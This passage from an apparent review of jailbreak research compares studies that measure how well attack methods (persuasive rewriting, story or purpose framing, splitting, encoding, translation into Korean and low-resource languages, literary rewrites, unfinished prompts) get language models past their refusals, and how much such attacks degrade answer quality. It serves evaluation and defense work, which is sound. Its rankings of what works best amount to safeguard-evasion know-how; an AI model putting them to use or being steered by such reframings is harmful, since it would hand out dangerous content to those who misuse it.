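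The most successful method, at 67%, rewrites a request and places it inside an ordinary-looking task. A method that spreads the request over a conversation came second at 61%. Refinement by a second model reached 50%, persuasion 49%, and a method that reorders the text of the request 42%. An encoding, a translation method and a splitting method all fell between 26% and 30%. The main comparison has no rate for direct requests, so the methods can be compared with each other but not with a direct request.

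Xu and colleagues also measured whether a method works on most models or only a few. If its success rates on *N* models are α₁ to α_N, their concentration index is

$$\text{CIPA} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j}\right)^2$$

With ten models, the index is 0.1 if a method works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. The top two methods scored 0.12 and 0.11, the splitting method scored 0.15, and the encoding and the automated search from a handwritten prompt each scored 0.16. The automated search succeeded 91–99% of the time on six models and 0–5% of the time on the other four, so its average of 58% is far from its success rate on any single model.

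The newer models were not always safer. Xu and colleagues describe a "qualitative leap" in the robustness of recent models, and three of the ten had average success rates of only 17–24%. But Qwen3-235B, one of the newest, averaged 62%, the same as Mistral 7B. A developer's approach to safety seems to matter more than a model's release date.

Chu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues had four methods and three models in common: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V3. Averaging over these three models alone gives a fairer comparison of the two studies:

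| Method | Chu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search from a handwritten prompt | 96% | 97% |
| Mutated handwritten prompts | 65% | 68% |
| Refinement by a second model | 67% | 53% |
| Splitting, with milder synonyms | 63% | 31% |

The two methods based on handwritten prompts scored almost the same in both studies, but splitting did half as well in the second. The choice of models can't explain this difference. The easy requests in the first study can't fully explain it either, because they should have raised the other methods' scores too. The studies used different graders, and one may have been more likely to accept the answers that split requests produce. The splitting method also searches for substitute words, so its success may depend on how long the search runs.

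The results for defenses were more consistent. On two open models, Xu and colleagues measured the share of successful attacks that each defense stopped. Llama Guard, Meta's external classifier, stopped at least 95% of the attacks from the two methods that used handwritten prompts, but only 33–36% of those from persuasion and 0–25% of those from refinement. This fits Chu and colleagues' finding that readable prompts newly written for each request are the hardest to filter.

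A single run may not be enough to rank these methods reliably. Xu and colleagues generated ten prompts with each method for each of 12 questions and reported the standard deviation of the results. If a share *p* of the ten prompts succeed, this is

$$\beta = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The standard deviation of a success-or-failure result can't exceed 0.5, and it is 0.3 for either one or nine successes in ten attempts. The method with the highest success rate had an average standard deviation of 0.44, so its result on a question often changed from one prompt to the next. Xu and colleagues treat a low value as a sign of a reliable attack, but a method that always fails also has a standard deviation of zero.

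### Counting partial answers

*Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) covers the most recent models in any of these comparisons. It tested 81 requests from four public datasets on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both directly and in 13 indirect formats. Three requests about copyright were tested in only three of the formats. Each prompt got one response, so unlike in the other studies, every format had the same number of attempts per request.

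Dhahbi and Thimmaraju treat a model's safeguards as four checkpoints. The first two check the words and purpose of a request, and the last two check the words and purpose of the answer. Each format targets one checkpoint. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since safety training affects all of a model's processing.

A grader placed each response on a scale from 0 for a full refusal to 3 for full compliance, with 1 and 2 for partial answers. The ordinary success rate counts only responses at level 3. The weighted rate gives partial credit:

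$$\text{weighted rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{level}_i}{3}$$

A response that refuses but reveals some specific details is at level 1, so it adds a third of a success. These are the averages over the three models:

| Type of request | Full compliance only | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5% | 12% |
| Changed characters, split text or milder wording | 6% | 13% |
| Legitimate purpose or story | 14% | 60% |
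| Purpose plus an unusual answer format | 40% | 72% |
| Purpose plus a different question | 40% | 80% |

Within the first group of formats, changed characters and split text each had a weighted rate of 9%, slightly below the rate for direct requests. Both formats had lower rates than direct requests on all three models. Some refusals mentioned the attempt to break up the request. Milder wording, which leaves nothing to decode, had a rate of 22%.

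Adding a legitimate purpose or a story raised full compliance by 9 percentage points over direct requests and the weighted rate by 48, so most of the change came from partial answers. The grader received only the category of harm, not the original request, so it may not have been able to tell whether these answers would help anyone.

This limitation matters even more for the last group, whose formats change the question. For example, instead of "How do I bake bread?" a user might ask how an inspector could tell that someone had been baking. A full answer might mention flour on the counter and a warm oven without explaining how to make a loaf. A grader given only the topic of baking can't judge whether the answer would help someone bake bread. So some of the 80% could be legitimate advice about detecting a crime.

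Dhahbi and Thimmaraju point out that the prompts in the last two groups also combine several changes. These prompts include a legitimate purpose as well as a new answer format or question, so the higher rates don't show that safeguards on the output are weaker than safeguards on the input. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the three models tested, graded the responses. It agreed with manual labels on 91 of 100 responses.

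When Dhahbi and Thimmaraju repeated part of the test ten times, only 49% of the combinations of prompt and model got the same level every time, while 92% stayed within one level. They concluded from the 92% figure that one run is enough, but one level can separate a refusal from a partial answer, or a partial answer from full compliance.

### Where the benchmarks agree

The table below compares the families across the four studies. The scales differ, so figures can only be compared within a row. The first row gives answer quality on GPT-4o, the second and third give average success rates, and the last gives weighted rates.

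| Benchmark | Year and models | Direct | Encoding | Translation | Splitting | Readable reframing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B | Refused by default | 0.37 or less | 0.37 or less | 0.37 or less | Up to 0.74 |
| Chu and colleagues | 2025: nine models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42% | 16–28% | 30% | 63% | 43–65% |
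| Xu and colleagues | 2026: ten models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B | None in main comparison | 27–42% | 30% | 26% | 40–67% |
| Dhahbi and Thimmaraju | 2026: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 9% | Not tested | 9% | 22–70% |

The reframing column covers roles, stories, justifications and rewriting by another model. It leaves out the formats in the last study that combine several changes, and the automated search that starts from a handwritten prompt and adds text that isn't always readable.

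The best readable reframing scored higher than every encoding and translation in all four studies, even though the studies used different requests, graders and models. This is the most reliable result in the table. It is less certain that reframings as a group are more effective, because the scores of the weaker ones overlap with those of the other families. In Xu and colleagues' study, for instance, the lowest reframing score was slightly below the score for reordered text.

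The studies' results differ most for splitting, which ranges from nearly as effective as the best reframings to slightly less effective than a direct request. This is partly because "splitting" covers different formats. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju cut the text into pieces for the model to join, so the joined text still contains the alarming words. The method in the two larger studies also replaces some words with milder ones, which makes it partly a reframing. That could explain why it did better than plain splitting, but not why the two larger studies got different results with it.

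Their results also differ on whether encoding helps an attacker. Chu and colleagues found lower average success rates for encoded requests than for direct ones, and so did Dhahbi and Thimmaraju. But on GPT-4 in the earlier study, encoded requests succeeded 49% of the time and direct ones 38%. The effect of an encoding depends on whether the model can read it and whether its developers have trained it to refuse encoded requests too.

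### Budget, tuning and age

Giving some methods more attempts than others also affects these rankings. In Chu and colleagues' study, a method that revises its prompts could make up to 50 changes per request, while an encoding got one attempt. When the researchers sent unchanged requests to the five small open models under 50 different sampling settings, at least one response succeeded for 68% of requests, compared with 40% when each request was sent directly once. Refinement by a second model, one of the strongest reframings, reached only 53–57% on the same five models.

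Token use varied just as widely in Xu and colleagues' study. On Llama 3 8B, a fixed template that presents the request as a coding task used about 900 tokens per request, the fewest of any method. The automated search used about 444,000, roughly 500 times as many. Across the ten models, the template's average success rate was 55% and the search's was 58%, so an attacker with a limited number of tokens would have little reason to choose the search.

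Some methods also adapt to a particular model. Refinement uses the target's own responses to improve the next prompt, and some automated methods need access to the model's internal calculations. Chu and colleagues could run the latter only on the five open models, so the averages in their ranking cover different sets of models. Refinement ranked above a computed suffix because it scored 64% across all nine models, while the suffix scored 57% on the five open ones. On those same five, refinement scored only 53%.

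Xu and colleagues tested how well prompts carry over between models by creating them on four models and sending them to three others. The automated search still succeeded 43% of the time and persuasion 36%, but splitting fell to 11% and encoding to 4%. The three new targets were all small or medium-sized open models, which may have had trouble decoding the encoded requests.

The age of a format matters because developers can train models on prompts that have been public for long enough. One handwritten role prompt tested by Chu and colleagues succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-3.5 but never on Llama 3 or 3.1. The researchers think the Llama models learned to recognize such prompts. On Llama 3.1, some methods succeeded less often than direct requests in the permissive categories, which suggests that the added text itself caused refusals.

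A low score for an old format may therefore mean only that developers have dealt with its best-known wording. Handwritten role prompts score near zero on Llama 3, for example, but the model might respond differently to a new role that nobody has published. A recent format has an advantage because fewer models could have been trained on it. Evaluators would need to write new examples for every family and test them alongside the old ones to tell whether a format is ineffective or its existing examples are just well known.

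### Choosing which formats to test

A benchmark's overall score also depends on which formats it includes. Maple and colleagues, whose benchmark design for MLCommons has four families, argue that well-known styles of jailbreak dominate existing tests while less visible ones get too little attention. A developer could then raise a model's score by training it against the popular styles, even if the model remained just as vulnerable to the rest. They also note that an auditor can't judge whether a benchmark covers enough if its makers don't explain how they chose which attacks to include.

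Dhahbi and Thimmaraju's results show how much the mix of formats can affect an overall rate. Their overall weighted rate is about 53%, but 10 of their 13 indirect formats reframe the request through a purpose, a story or a changed question. Averaging the same responses within each family first, then weighting encoding, splitting and reframing equally, lowers the rate to about 28%.

Maple and colleagues choose formats from a fixed list of families, with several variants of each where needed, and report results for each family separately. They divide the formats into three tiers. The benchmark's reported results come from the first tier, and the other two give researchers wider coverage. Evaluators must document how they generate each prompt so that others can repeat the test.

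Equal coverage makes scores easier to compare over time, but the average doesn't measure risk, because someone seeking a harmful answer would use whichever format works. The near-perfect scores for the best of 37 methods illustrate this. A model that resists three families and fails on the fourth could have a reassuring average and still be easy to misuse.

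## Experiments that change one feature of a request

A benchmark can show that one method succeeds more often than another without showing why. When a second model rewrites a request as a persuasive argument, for example, the result is usually longer than the original, uses milder words, and adds a reason for asking. Any of these changes could explain a higher success rate. To separate their effects, researchers write two versions of the same request that differ in one feature and send both to the same model.

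Suppose that out of *n* requests, *b* get an answer only in the changed version and *c* get one only in the original. The effect of the change is then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

Requests with the same outcome in both versions cancel out, so differences in difficulty between requests matter much less. Reporting *b* and *c*, the numbers of requests whose outcome changed in each direction, separately is useful because a difference near zero can mean either that the change had no effect or that it had opposite effects on different requests.

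Even a paired experiment can mislead if the researchers chose prompts because they had already worked. For example, a tester might draft 100 prompts, each with a 30% chance of working in English and a separate 30% chance of working in Korean. If the tester translates only the 30 that work in English, about nine will work in Korean, even though the model is equally likely to refuse in both languages. Almost any change to prompts chosen this way will tend to lower their success rate.

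### English and Korean versions of the same tasks

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the American company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, varies the language of a request separately from its national setting. Its 1,235 tasks cover chemical, nuclear and similar weapons (389), crime and fraud (382), political violence (370), and sensitive military or infrastructure information (94). Each task pairs an elaborate prompt, which usually disguises or justifies the request, with a harmless prompt on a similar topic.

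Native Korean speakers translated the prompts. For 670 tasks that mention particular places or institutions, they also wrote versions that replace the American ones with Korean equivalents, so each of these tasks has four combinations of language and setting. The other 565 tasks have no national setting, so each has only an English and a Korean version.

The researchers tested 14 models. Five, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were closed models, which users can reach only through a company's service. Another five were general-purpose open models, whose weights anyone can download, and four came from Korean developers.

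The main measure is a risk score. Every task has its own list of up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful content, and each question has a weight *w* from 1 to 3 for severity. A panel of three models answers the questions by majority vote, with *y* = 1 for yes and 0 for no. A refusal scores zero, and any other response to task *t* scores

$$r_t = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The risk score is the average of *r* over all tasks, multiplied by 100. If the task were to explain how to bake bread, the questions might cover the ingredients (weight 1), the quantities (2), and the oven temperature and time (3). A response that gave the ingredients and the oven settings but no quantities would score 4/6, or about 0.67.

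On tasks without a national setting, the risk score was about 10 points lower in Korean than in English. It fell for 12 of the 14 models and in all four subject areas, by 8 to 13 points. Moving the setting from the United States to Korea lowered the score by about 4 more points, and lowered it for every model when the prompt was in English. In about 1,050 cases, changing only the language changed whether a model refused. The model refused only the Korean version in about two thirds of these cases and only the English version in the rest.

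For two of the 14 models, switching the language to Korean made significantly less difference when the setting was already Korean. Testing these models with translated prompts that keep an American setting may therefore give misleading results for Korean users, who would more often ask about Korean places and institutions.

Grading errors could account for part of the drop, because the panel was less accurate in Korean. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.86 on the original English prompts and 0.75 on the Korean translations. When people graded responses to 97 tasks, they too found less harm in Korean for all five models in that check, although the difference was significant for only two. The evidence therefore seems stronger that there was a drop than for how large it was.

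### The same aims as direct requests

Lee and colleagues then turned all 1,235 elaborate prompts into direct requests. A language model condensed each one to a sentence or two, with no role, story, justification or encoding, and people reviewed the results. The harmful aim had to stay obvious, and the direct request could not ask for more than the original. Another model classified each response as a refusal or compliance, counting partial and very general answers as compliance.

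The models complied with an average of 9.6% of the direct requests. According to the same classifier, closed models had answered about 39% of the elaborate English prompts and open models about 77%. This is good evidence that the way a request is presented affects compliance, because the underlying aims were the same. It doesn't show which feature of the presentation was responsible, since the elaborate prompts combined several tactics and were much longer. The testers had also developed them to work against models of this kind, so the difference is probably larger than it would be for unrefined prompts.

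Translating the direct requests into Korean lowered compliance by only about 0.9 points on average. This doesn't show that the effect of Korean nearly disappeared, because the 10-point drop for elaborate prompts is in the risk score, which also depends on what an answer contains. For example, if a model answers 40 of 100 requests in each language, and its answers score 0.50 in English and 0.25 in Korean, the risk score falls from 20 to 10 while compliance stays at 40%.

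The refusal rates for the elaborate prompts allow a fairer comparison. The table shows how many points each measure rose or fell when the language changed from English to Korean.

| Measure | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score, elaborate prompts | −4.0 | −13.7 |
| Share answered, elaborate prompts | −4.7 | −3.3 |
| Share answered, direct requests | −4.5 | +6.0 |
| Share answered, harmless counterparts | −4.3 | −1.3 |

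Writing requests in Korean reduced the share that closed models answered by almost the same amount whether the requests were elaborate or direct. For direct requests, the average effect across all models was small because Korean increased the share that open models answered.

The +6.0 for open models covers only the five general-purpose ones, all of which complied more often in Korean. The other figures in the open-model column seem to include the four Korean-developed models too, because the class averages add up to the overall 10 points only if those models are counted. Two of those four complied much less often with direct requests in Korean, by 15.0 and 7.1 points, and the other two hardly changed. Across all nine, compliance rose by only about 1 point.

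### Two explanations for the Korean results

Lee and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is prompt specialization. Testers had refined the elaborate prompts in English, largely against American models, and translation may spoil the details that made them work. The second is that models treat Korean itself as a sign of risk and respond more cautiously.

Specialization is plausible because of how the prompts were written. Of the 1,235 tasks, 739 came from *FORTRESS*, an earlier English benchmark (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025). Its human testers probed existing models and then wrote prompts to get past them. About a fifth of the prompts targeted models from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the rest targeted other developers' models. Knight and colleagues divided the prompts this way because prompts tend to work best on models similar to those used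 to select them. The same reasoning applies to language, as in the example of the tester who kept 30 prompts.

If specialization explains the drop, other changes to the prompts should also weaken them, and the drop should disappear when the requests have no packaging. The results at least partly support both predictions. Moving the setting to Korea lowered the risk score for all 14 models even when the prompt stayed in English, and the general-purpose open models became more compliant in Korean when the requests were direct.

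General caution better explains the closed models' lower compliance in Korean, because they also refused more of the harmless counterparts. They refused 7.0% of these in English, 11.3% in Korean, and 14.7% when both the language and the setting were Korean. Caution doesn't explain the open models' results as well. They refused slightly more harmless requests in Korean, but the general-purpose open models also answered more of the plainly harmful requests. The open models may be worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Korean.

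Extra refusals also can't explain most of the open models' 13.7-point drop in risk. Refusals rose by only 3.3 points, which could lower risk by at most 3.3 points, so the answers themselves must have contained less harmful detail. The four Korean-developed models showed the same pattern, with answers that scored 4 to 19 points lower in Korean, so weak Korean may not be the reason for the vaguer answers. Specialization could also explain them, if a prompt that has become less effective gets a vaguer answer.

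In a cleaner test, testers would write and refine prompts in Korean and then translate them into English. The English versions should score lower if specialization is the cause. If Korean still scored lower, caution would be the better explanation.

### Translation into other languages

The Korean results seem to contradict earlier findings that translation weakens refusal. The choice of language explains part of the conflict. The best-known results concern languages with little written text, such as Scots Gaelic. Researchers who tried to reproduce the 43% success rate for Scots Gaelic had difficulty getting useful answers. Korean has far more text, and Lee and colleagues class it as a medium-resource language.

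Lee and colleagues also repeated an earlier test with 13 newer models. The original test used MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages, and found much higher rates of unsafe answers in low-resource languages. This time, the rate was 24.5% in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the gap varied widely between models. Seven of the 13 were slightly safer in low-resource languages, while two models with about eight billion parameters were less safe there by 9.4 and 17.4 percentage points. Lee and colleagues state that the gap was within 1 point for every leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although their own results show a gap of 2.8 points for one of these models.

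Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used the same requests on a larger scale. They collected 1.9 million responses, ten to every request in each language, from 61 configurations of models by five developers. In 22 configurations, unsafe answers were most common in English. One developer's models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the older findings would predict. The 61 configurations represent only 16 models at different sampling settings, and 16 of the 22 exceptions came from one other developer, so the results show exceptions to the usual pattern rather than a reversal of it.

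A model might look safe in a low-resource language only because it can't understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked this for the developer whose models did worst in English. They classed only 2.2% of the responses as failures of understanding, and correcting for these changed the unsafe rates by less than 1 percentage point. The unsafe rate in English remained 6 to 9 points higher than in the low-resource languages.

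To separate the possible causes, the researchers borrowed a method from educational testing, where it distinguishes a student's ability from the difficulty of a question. The chance that model *j* responds safely to request *i* in language *L* is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first pair of terms describes the model: θ is its general safety and δ is how much safer or less safe it is in that language. The rest describe the difficulty of responding safely: β is the difficulty of the request in English, γ is what the language adds for every request, and τ is what it adds for that request in particular. The factor α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero.

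Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few serious mistranslations produced some of the most extreme values. Requests about physical harms, such as theft and weapons, were more likely to have a high τ. A translated benchmark can therefore give a misleading average if its mix of topics happens to suit one language.

Responses to the same request also varied more in low-resource languages, so a single response is a less reliable guide to the model's usual behavior than in English. Even where average refusal rates are equal, someone who can try many times may be more likely to get the model to comply in a low-resource language.

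### Persuasion with matched controls

The ranking studies found persuasive rewriting among the more successful methods, but their rewrites changed much else besides the persuasion. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, paired each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length, tone and context. They tested seven principles of influence from social psychology on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, using requests for instructions to make six regulated substances. They ran 500 conversations for every combination, for a total of 126,000.

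Compliance rose from 35.3% with the controls to 51.3% with persuasion. Persuasion raised compliance in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19.

| Principle | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% |
| Unity (shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
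| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |

The commitment pair changed more than one feature, because the persuasive version included an earlier exchange on a related topic and the control did not. Without that pair, the averages are about 34% and 46%, so the effect falls from 16 points to 12.

The commitment control was simply the direct request, so it also serves as a baseline for the other principles. It got 47% compliance, more than the persuasive versions for unity, authority, reciprocity and liking. For those four principles, both the control and the persuasive version added a scenario or other context, which seems to have made refusal more likely. Persuasion then raised compliance, though not to the level of the direct request. A matched control shows whether a persuasive cue has an effect, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the whole prompt helps an attacker needs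 to compare it with the direct request.

The large number of conversations makes each percentage precise, but it doesn't make up for testing only one pair of prompts for each principle. The controls alone ranged from 19% to 57%, a range larger than any of the persuasion effects. Meincke and colleagues therefore warn against using the results to rank the principles.

The choice of substances also affects how far the results apply. After a pilot, the researchers picked substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, where a cue has the most room to change the outcome. A rise from 35.3% to 51.3% multiplies the odds of compliance by about 1.9. If persuasion multiplied the odds by the same amount for a request with a 1% compliance rate, that rate would rise only to about 1.9%. Nobody has shown that the effect on the odds stays constant, but the calculation shows why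 a 16-point increase shouldn't be assumed for requests that models almost always refuse.

The team's preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), found a larger effect on the older GPT-4o mini, with persuasion raising compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. The newer models were set to reason before answering, which may have reduced the effect, and their reasoning sometimes referred to the persuasion attempt. But the earlier study also used a milder request, to insult the user, so the smaller effect can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

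### Literary and scholarly style

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite harmful requests from AILuminate, a public benchmark from MLCommons, in five literary or scholarly styles. Across 31 models, the original requests had an attack success rate of 3.84%. The rewritten versions averaged about 55%, from 37% for the weakest style to 65% for the strongest. The rate rose across the categories of harm and for every developer, though the increase ranged from 14 to 72.5 percentage points.

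These differences are very large, but the rewrites changed more than style. Each one also added an analytical task, such as interpreting or translating the text, designed to produce the same information as an answer to the original request. A model might refuse the original and answer the rewrite because of the unfamiliar style, the task, or the combination of the two. Testing two more versions, one with only the new style and one with only the task, would separate these effects.

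The baseline may also be unusually low because developers could have trained their models on requests like those in a public benchmark, whereas the rewrites were new. Galisai and colleagues see the gap as evidence that models recognize familiar wording instead of tracking what the user wants. The result is also consistent with models identifying the user's purpose but giving more weight to completing the assigned task.

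The grading adds some uncertainty too. A panel of three models labeled the responses, and one of them had also written the rewrites. The panel counted a response as unsafe if it gave harmful instructions or engaged positively with an unsafe request by offering advice, so some of the successes may be answers that gave little useful help. This is unlikely to explain a gap of 51 points, but the share of useful answers could be well below 55%.

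### Complete and incomplete prompts

A much smaller change is to leave a sentence unfinished. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) compared 210 complete harmful questions with versions that broke off partway through a sentence. The unfinished versions still stated the topic and aim in full, so the model didn't have to piece the request together. The researchers tested nine kinds of unfinished ending on open models, most of them small.

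On average, 26.4% of the complete prompts and 38.4% of the incomplete ones got a harmful response, counting any response with a harmfulness score above zero. A stricter threshold of 0.5 lowered the rates to 13.8% and 25.0% but barely changed the gap between them in percentage points. The rates also depended on the grader. In a check on one model and one kind of ending, the main grader rated more responses as harmful than people did, with 32.9% versus 24.8% for complete prompts and 63.3% versus 47.1% for incomplete ones.

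Kim and colleagues found that models tended to finish the sentence before refusing. A language model predicts what comes next, and a refusal rarely fits in the middle of a sentence. This may matter less in ordinary chat, where special markers separate the user's message from the model's reply. When the researchers added these markers, the gap fell from 25 points to 1.5 in one eight-billion-parameter model, but grew from 8 points to 23 in a four-billion-parameter model from another developer. The markers don't offer reliable protection, but an evaluator who leaves them out may be measuring how a model continues a text instead of how it answers a user.

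Two of the nine endings instead produced fewer harmful responses than the complete question. One introduced a hypothetical and the other a correction. Kim and colleagues suggest that a hypothetical makes the request seem less like an instruction and that a correction leads the model to re-evaluate the earlier text, but they didn't test either idea. Because the effects varied so much, the 12-point average depends on which endings the researchers chose, and a test with only one kind of ending could have found either a weakness or an apparent safeguard.

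## What encoding and splitting cost the model

A model can read a request directly when it comes with a story or a justification, but it has to decode an encoded request or join the pieces of a split one before it can answer. It may make mistakes in doing so.

### Three stages of a useful answer

To give a useful answer to a reversible transformation or a partial reconstruction, a model has to recover the request, decide to answer it, and answer it well. If a response is worth nothing when the model misreads or refuses the request, the average usefulness of its responses is

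$$U = P(\text{recovers}) \times P(\text{answers} \mid \text{recovers}) \times Q$$

where *Q* is the average quality of the answers, from 0 to 1.

A hypothetical model correctly decodes 40% of the requests in some encoding and answers 70% of those, with an average answer quality of 0.5. Its usefulness on the encoded requests is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.14. When the same requests arrive as readable text, the model understands all of them and answers 20%, with an average quality of 0.9, so its usefulness is 1.0 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The model is more useful on the readable requests, even though it refuses 80% of them.

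Counting refusals would suggest the opposite. Of 100 encoded requests, the model correctly decodes 40, refusing 12 and answering 28. Its replies to the other 60 don't address the request. Keyword matching would count the 28 answers and the 60 unrelated replies as successes, for a total of 88, compared with 20 for the readable version.

Refusals and usefulness can rise together. Suppose a stronger model recovers 90% of the encoded requests and answers with a quality of 0.8, but is just as willing as before to answer the requests it recovers. It refuses 27 requests in 100 instead of 12, and usefulness rises from 0.14 to about 0.50. An evaluator who tracked only refusals would conclude that the stronger model was safer.

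The middle term is hard to compare between formats because the 40 encoded requests that the model recovers may be the short or simple ones, which it might have answered more readily in plain words too. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), which translates parts of prompts, has the same problem. When a model was asked to recover the content of each prompt, it got both of the checked parts right in 1,895 of 2,693 cases. The study uses the results for recovered prompts only as a sensitivity check, because translating a prompt also changes whether the model understands it.

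### Measuring the loss apart from refusal

To measure how format affects the quality of answers, Souly and colleagues tested the 37 methods from their ranking in two settings where the model had no reason to refuse. In the first, they sent the same harmful requests to Dolphin, an open model whose developers had trained away its safety tuning. Dolphin answers whatever the format, so differences in its scores should come from how well it understood and answered the requests. In the second, they applied the methods to 171 harmless exam questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and sent them to GPT-4o.

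The methods that drew the fewest refusals from safety-tuned models tended to produce both the worst answers from Dolphin and the lowest exam scores from GPT-4o. Souly and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks generally harm a model's capabilities, an effect they noticed most with unusual encodings.

Part of that correlation may come from counting refusals by keyword matching. A method that confuses a model produces poor answers and few stock refusal phrases, so it appears both to get past safety training and to reduce ability, even if the model never complies with a harmful request. GPT-4o may also have refused some harmless exam questions because of the suspicious text around them, which would look like a loss of ability. Neither problem explains away the low scores on Dolphin, but both weaken the idea that getting past safety training itself makes answers worse.

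Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, kept refusal in the experiment and made the questions harmless instead. They chose maths and biology questions with known answers and made models refuse them, either with an instruction in the system prompt or with extra training. They then used jailbreaks to get answers and checked whether the answers were correct. Their measure of capability loss, which they call the jailbreak tax, is

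$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy under the jailbreak}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

The jailbreak tax is the share of its accuracy that a model loses under a jailbreak, compared with its accuracy before the researchers taught it to refuse. If a model got 90% of questions right before that training and gets 45% of its jailbroken answers right, the tax is 50%. The accuracy under the jailbreak covers only the questions that the model answered, so a method that rarely gets the model to answer can still have a low tax.

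The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, depending on the method. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school maths problems, but refinement by a second model reduced its accuracy by about 91%, to about 8%. A system prompt that cancelled the instruction to refuse was among the methods that barely lowered accuracy, so the losses came from the jailbreaks and not from any damage the refusal instruction had done to the model's ability to do maths.

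Nikolić and colleagues also tested refusals that a developer had trained into its model. They reworded maths problems to mention things like weapons or drugs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. For comparison, they wrote equally odd but harmless versions about unicorns and magic potions. Two methods that rewrite the context around the question got answers to over 99% of the sinister versions, but accuracy was up to 26% lower than on the harmless ones.

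Unlike Souly and colleagues, they found no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced the model's performance. The losses weren't consistently larger on harder maths problems, and they were similar for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. But none of the eight methods they tested encoded or split a request. The closest was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili, so the study gives little evidence about what happens when a model first has to work out what the question is.

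### Twenty-eight methods on five Claude models

The largest study of encoded questions comes from Anthropic. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreak methods, 19 of which use ciphers to encode the model's input or output. The other nine use role-play, injected instructions, computed strings and similar techniques. Most of the methods came from people who had attacked Anthropic's deployed safeguards for its bug bounty program or as professional testers.

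The researchers applied the methods to harmless multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and WMDP tests knowledge related to biological weapons. VCT covers virology, ProtocolQA covers laboratory procedures, and CloningScenarios covers multi-step DNA cloning. Since the questions are harmless, the results mostly reflect whether a model could recover a question and answer it correctly, rather than whether it was willing to answer.

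The researchers added one of ten prompting strategies to each question, such as asking the model to reason first or to decode everything before answering. They then applied the method and checked the final answer. They kept the best of the ten strategies for each method and benchmark, because a real attacker would also look for the most effective way to ask. They did the same for the undisguised questions.

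The table gives the percentage of correct answers without a disguise, then the average under the 28 methods. The last row averages the relative losses on the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6 → 39.1 | 70.2 → 51.4 | 74.2 → 56.6 | 83.3 → 68.5 | 85.9 → 70.9 | 92.4 → 87.3 |
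| WMDP biology | 82.2 → 55.1 | 85.5 → 73.8 | 86.4 → 77.8 | 88.5 → 82.4 | 88.7 → 83.5 | 89.9 → 87.8 |
| VCT (text only) | 47.9 → 32.7 | 58.3 → 38.6 | 61.5 → 48.8 | 71.9 → 63.8 | 70.8 → 62.4 | 71.9 → 67.4 |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7 → 37.5 | 62.0 → 51.1 | 62.0 → 55.0 | 68.5 → 64.5 | 67.6 → 64.6 | 66.7 → 66.7 |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6 → 39.7 | 63.6 → 44.7 | 66.7 → 48.4 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 97.0 → 73.2 |
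| Average relative loss | 33.1% | 24.3% | 18.6% | 11.8% | 11.4% | 7.7% |

The average loss falls from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking before it answers. The last two columns show the same model with different amounts of thinking, so extra thinking alone cut the loss by about a third. With maximum thinking, Opus 4.6 did better on every benchmark with disguised questions than Sonnet 4.5 did with plain ones. Someone who has to disguise a question to get an answer might therefore do better with a strong model than with a weaker one that answers the plain question.

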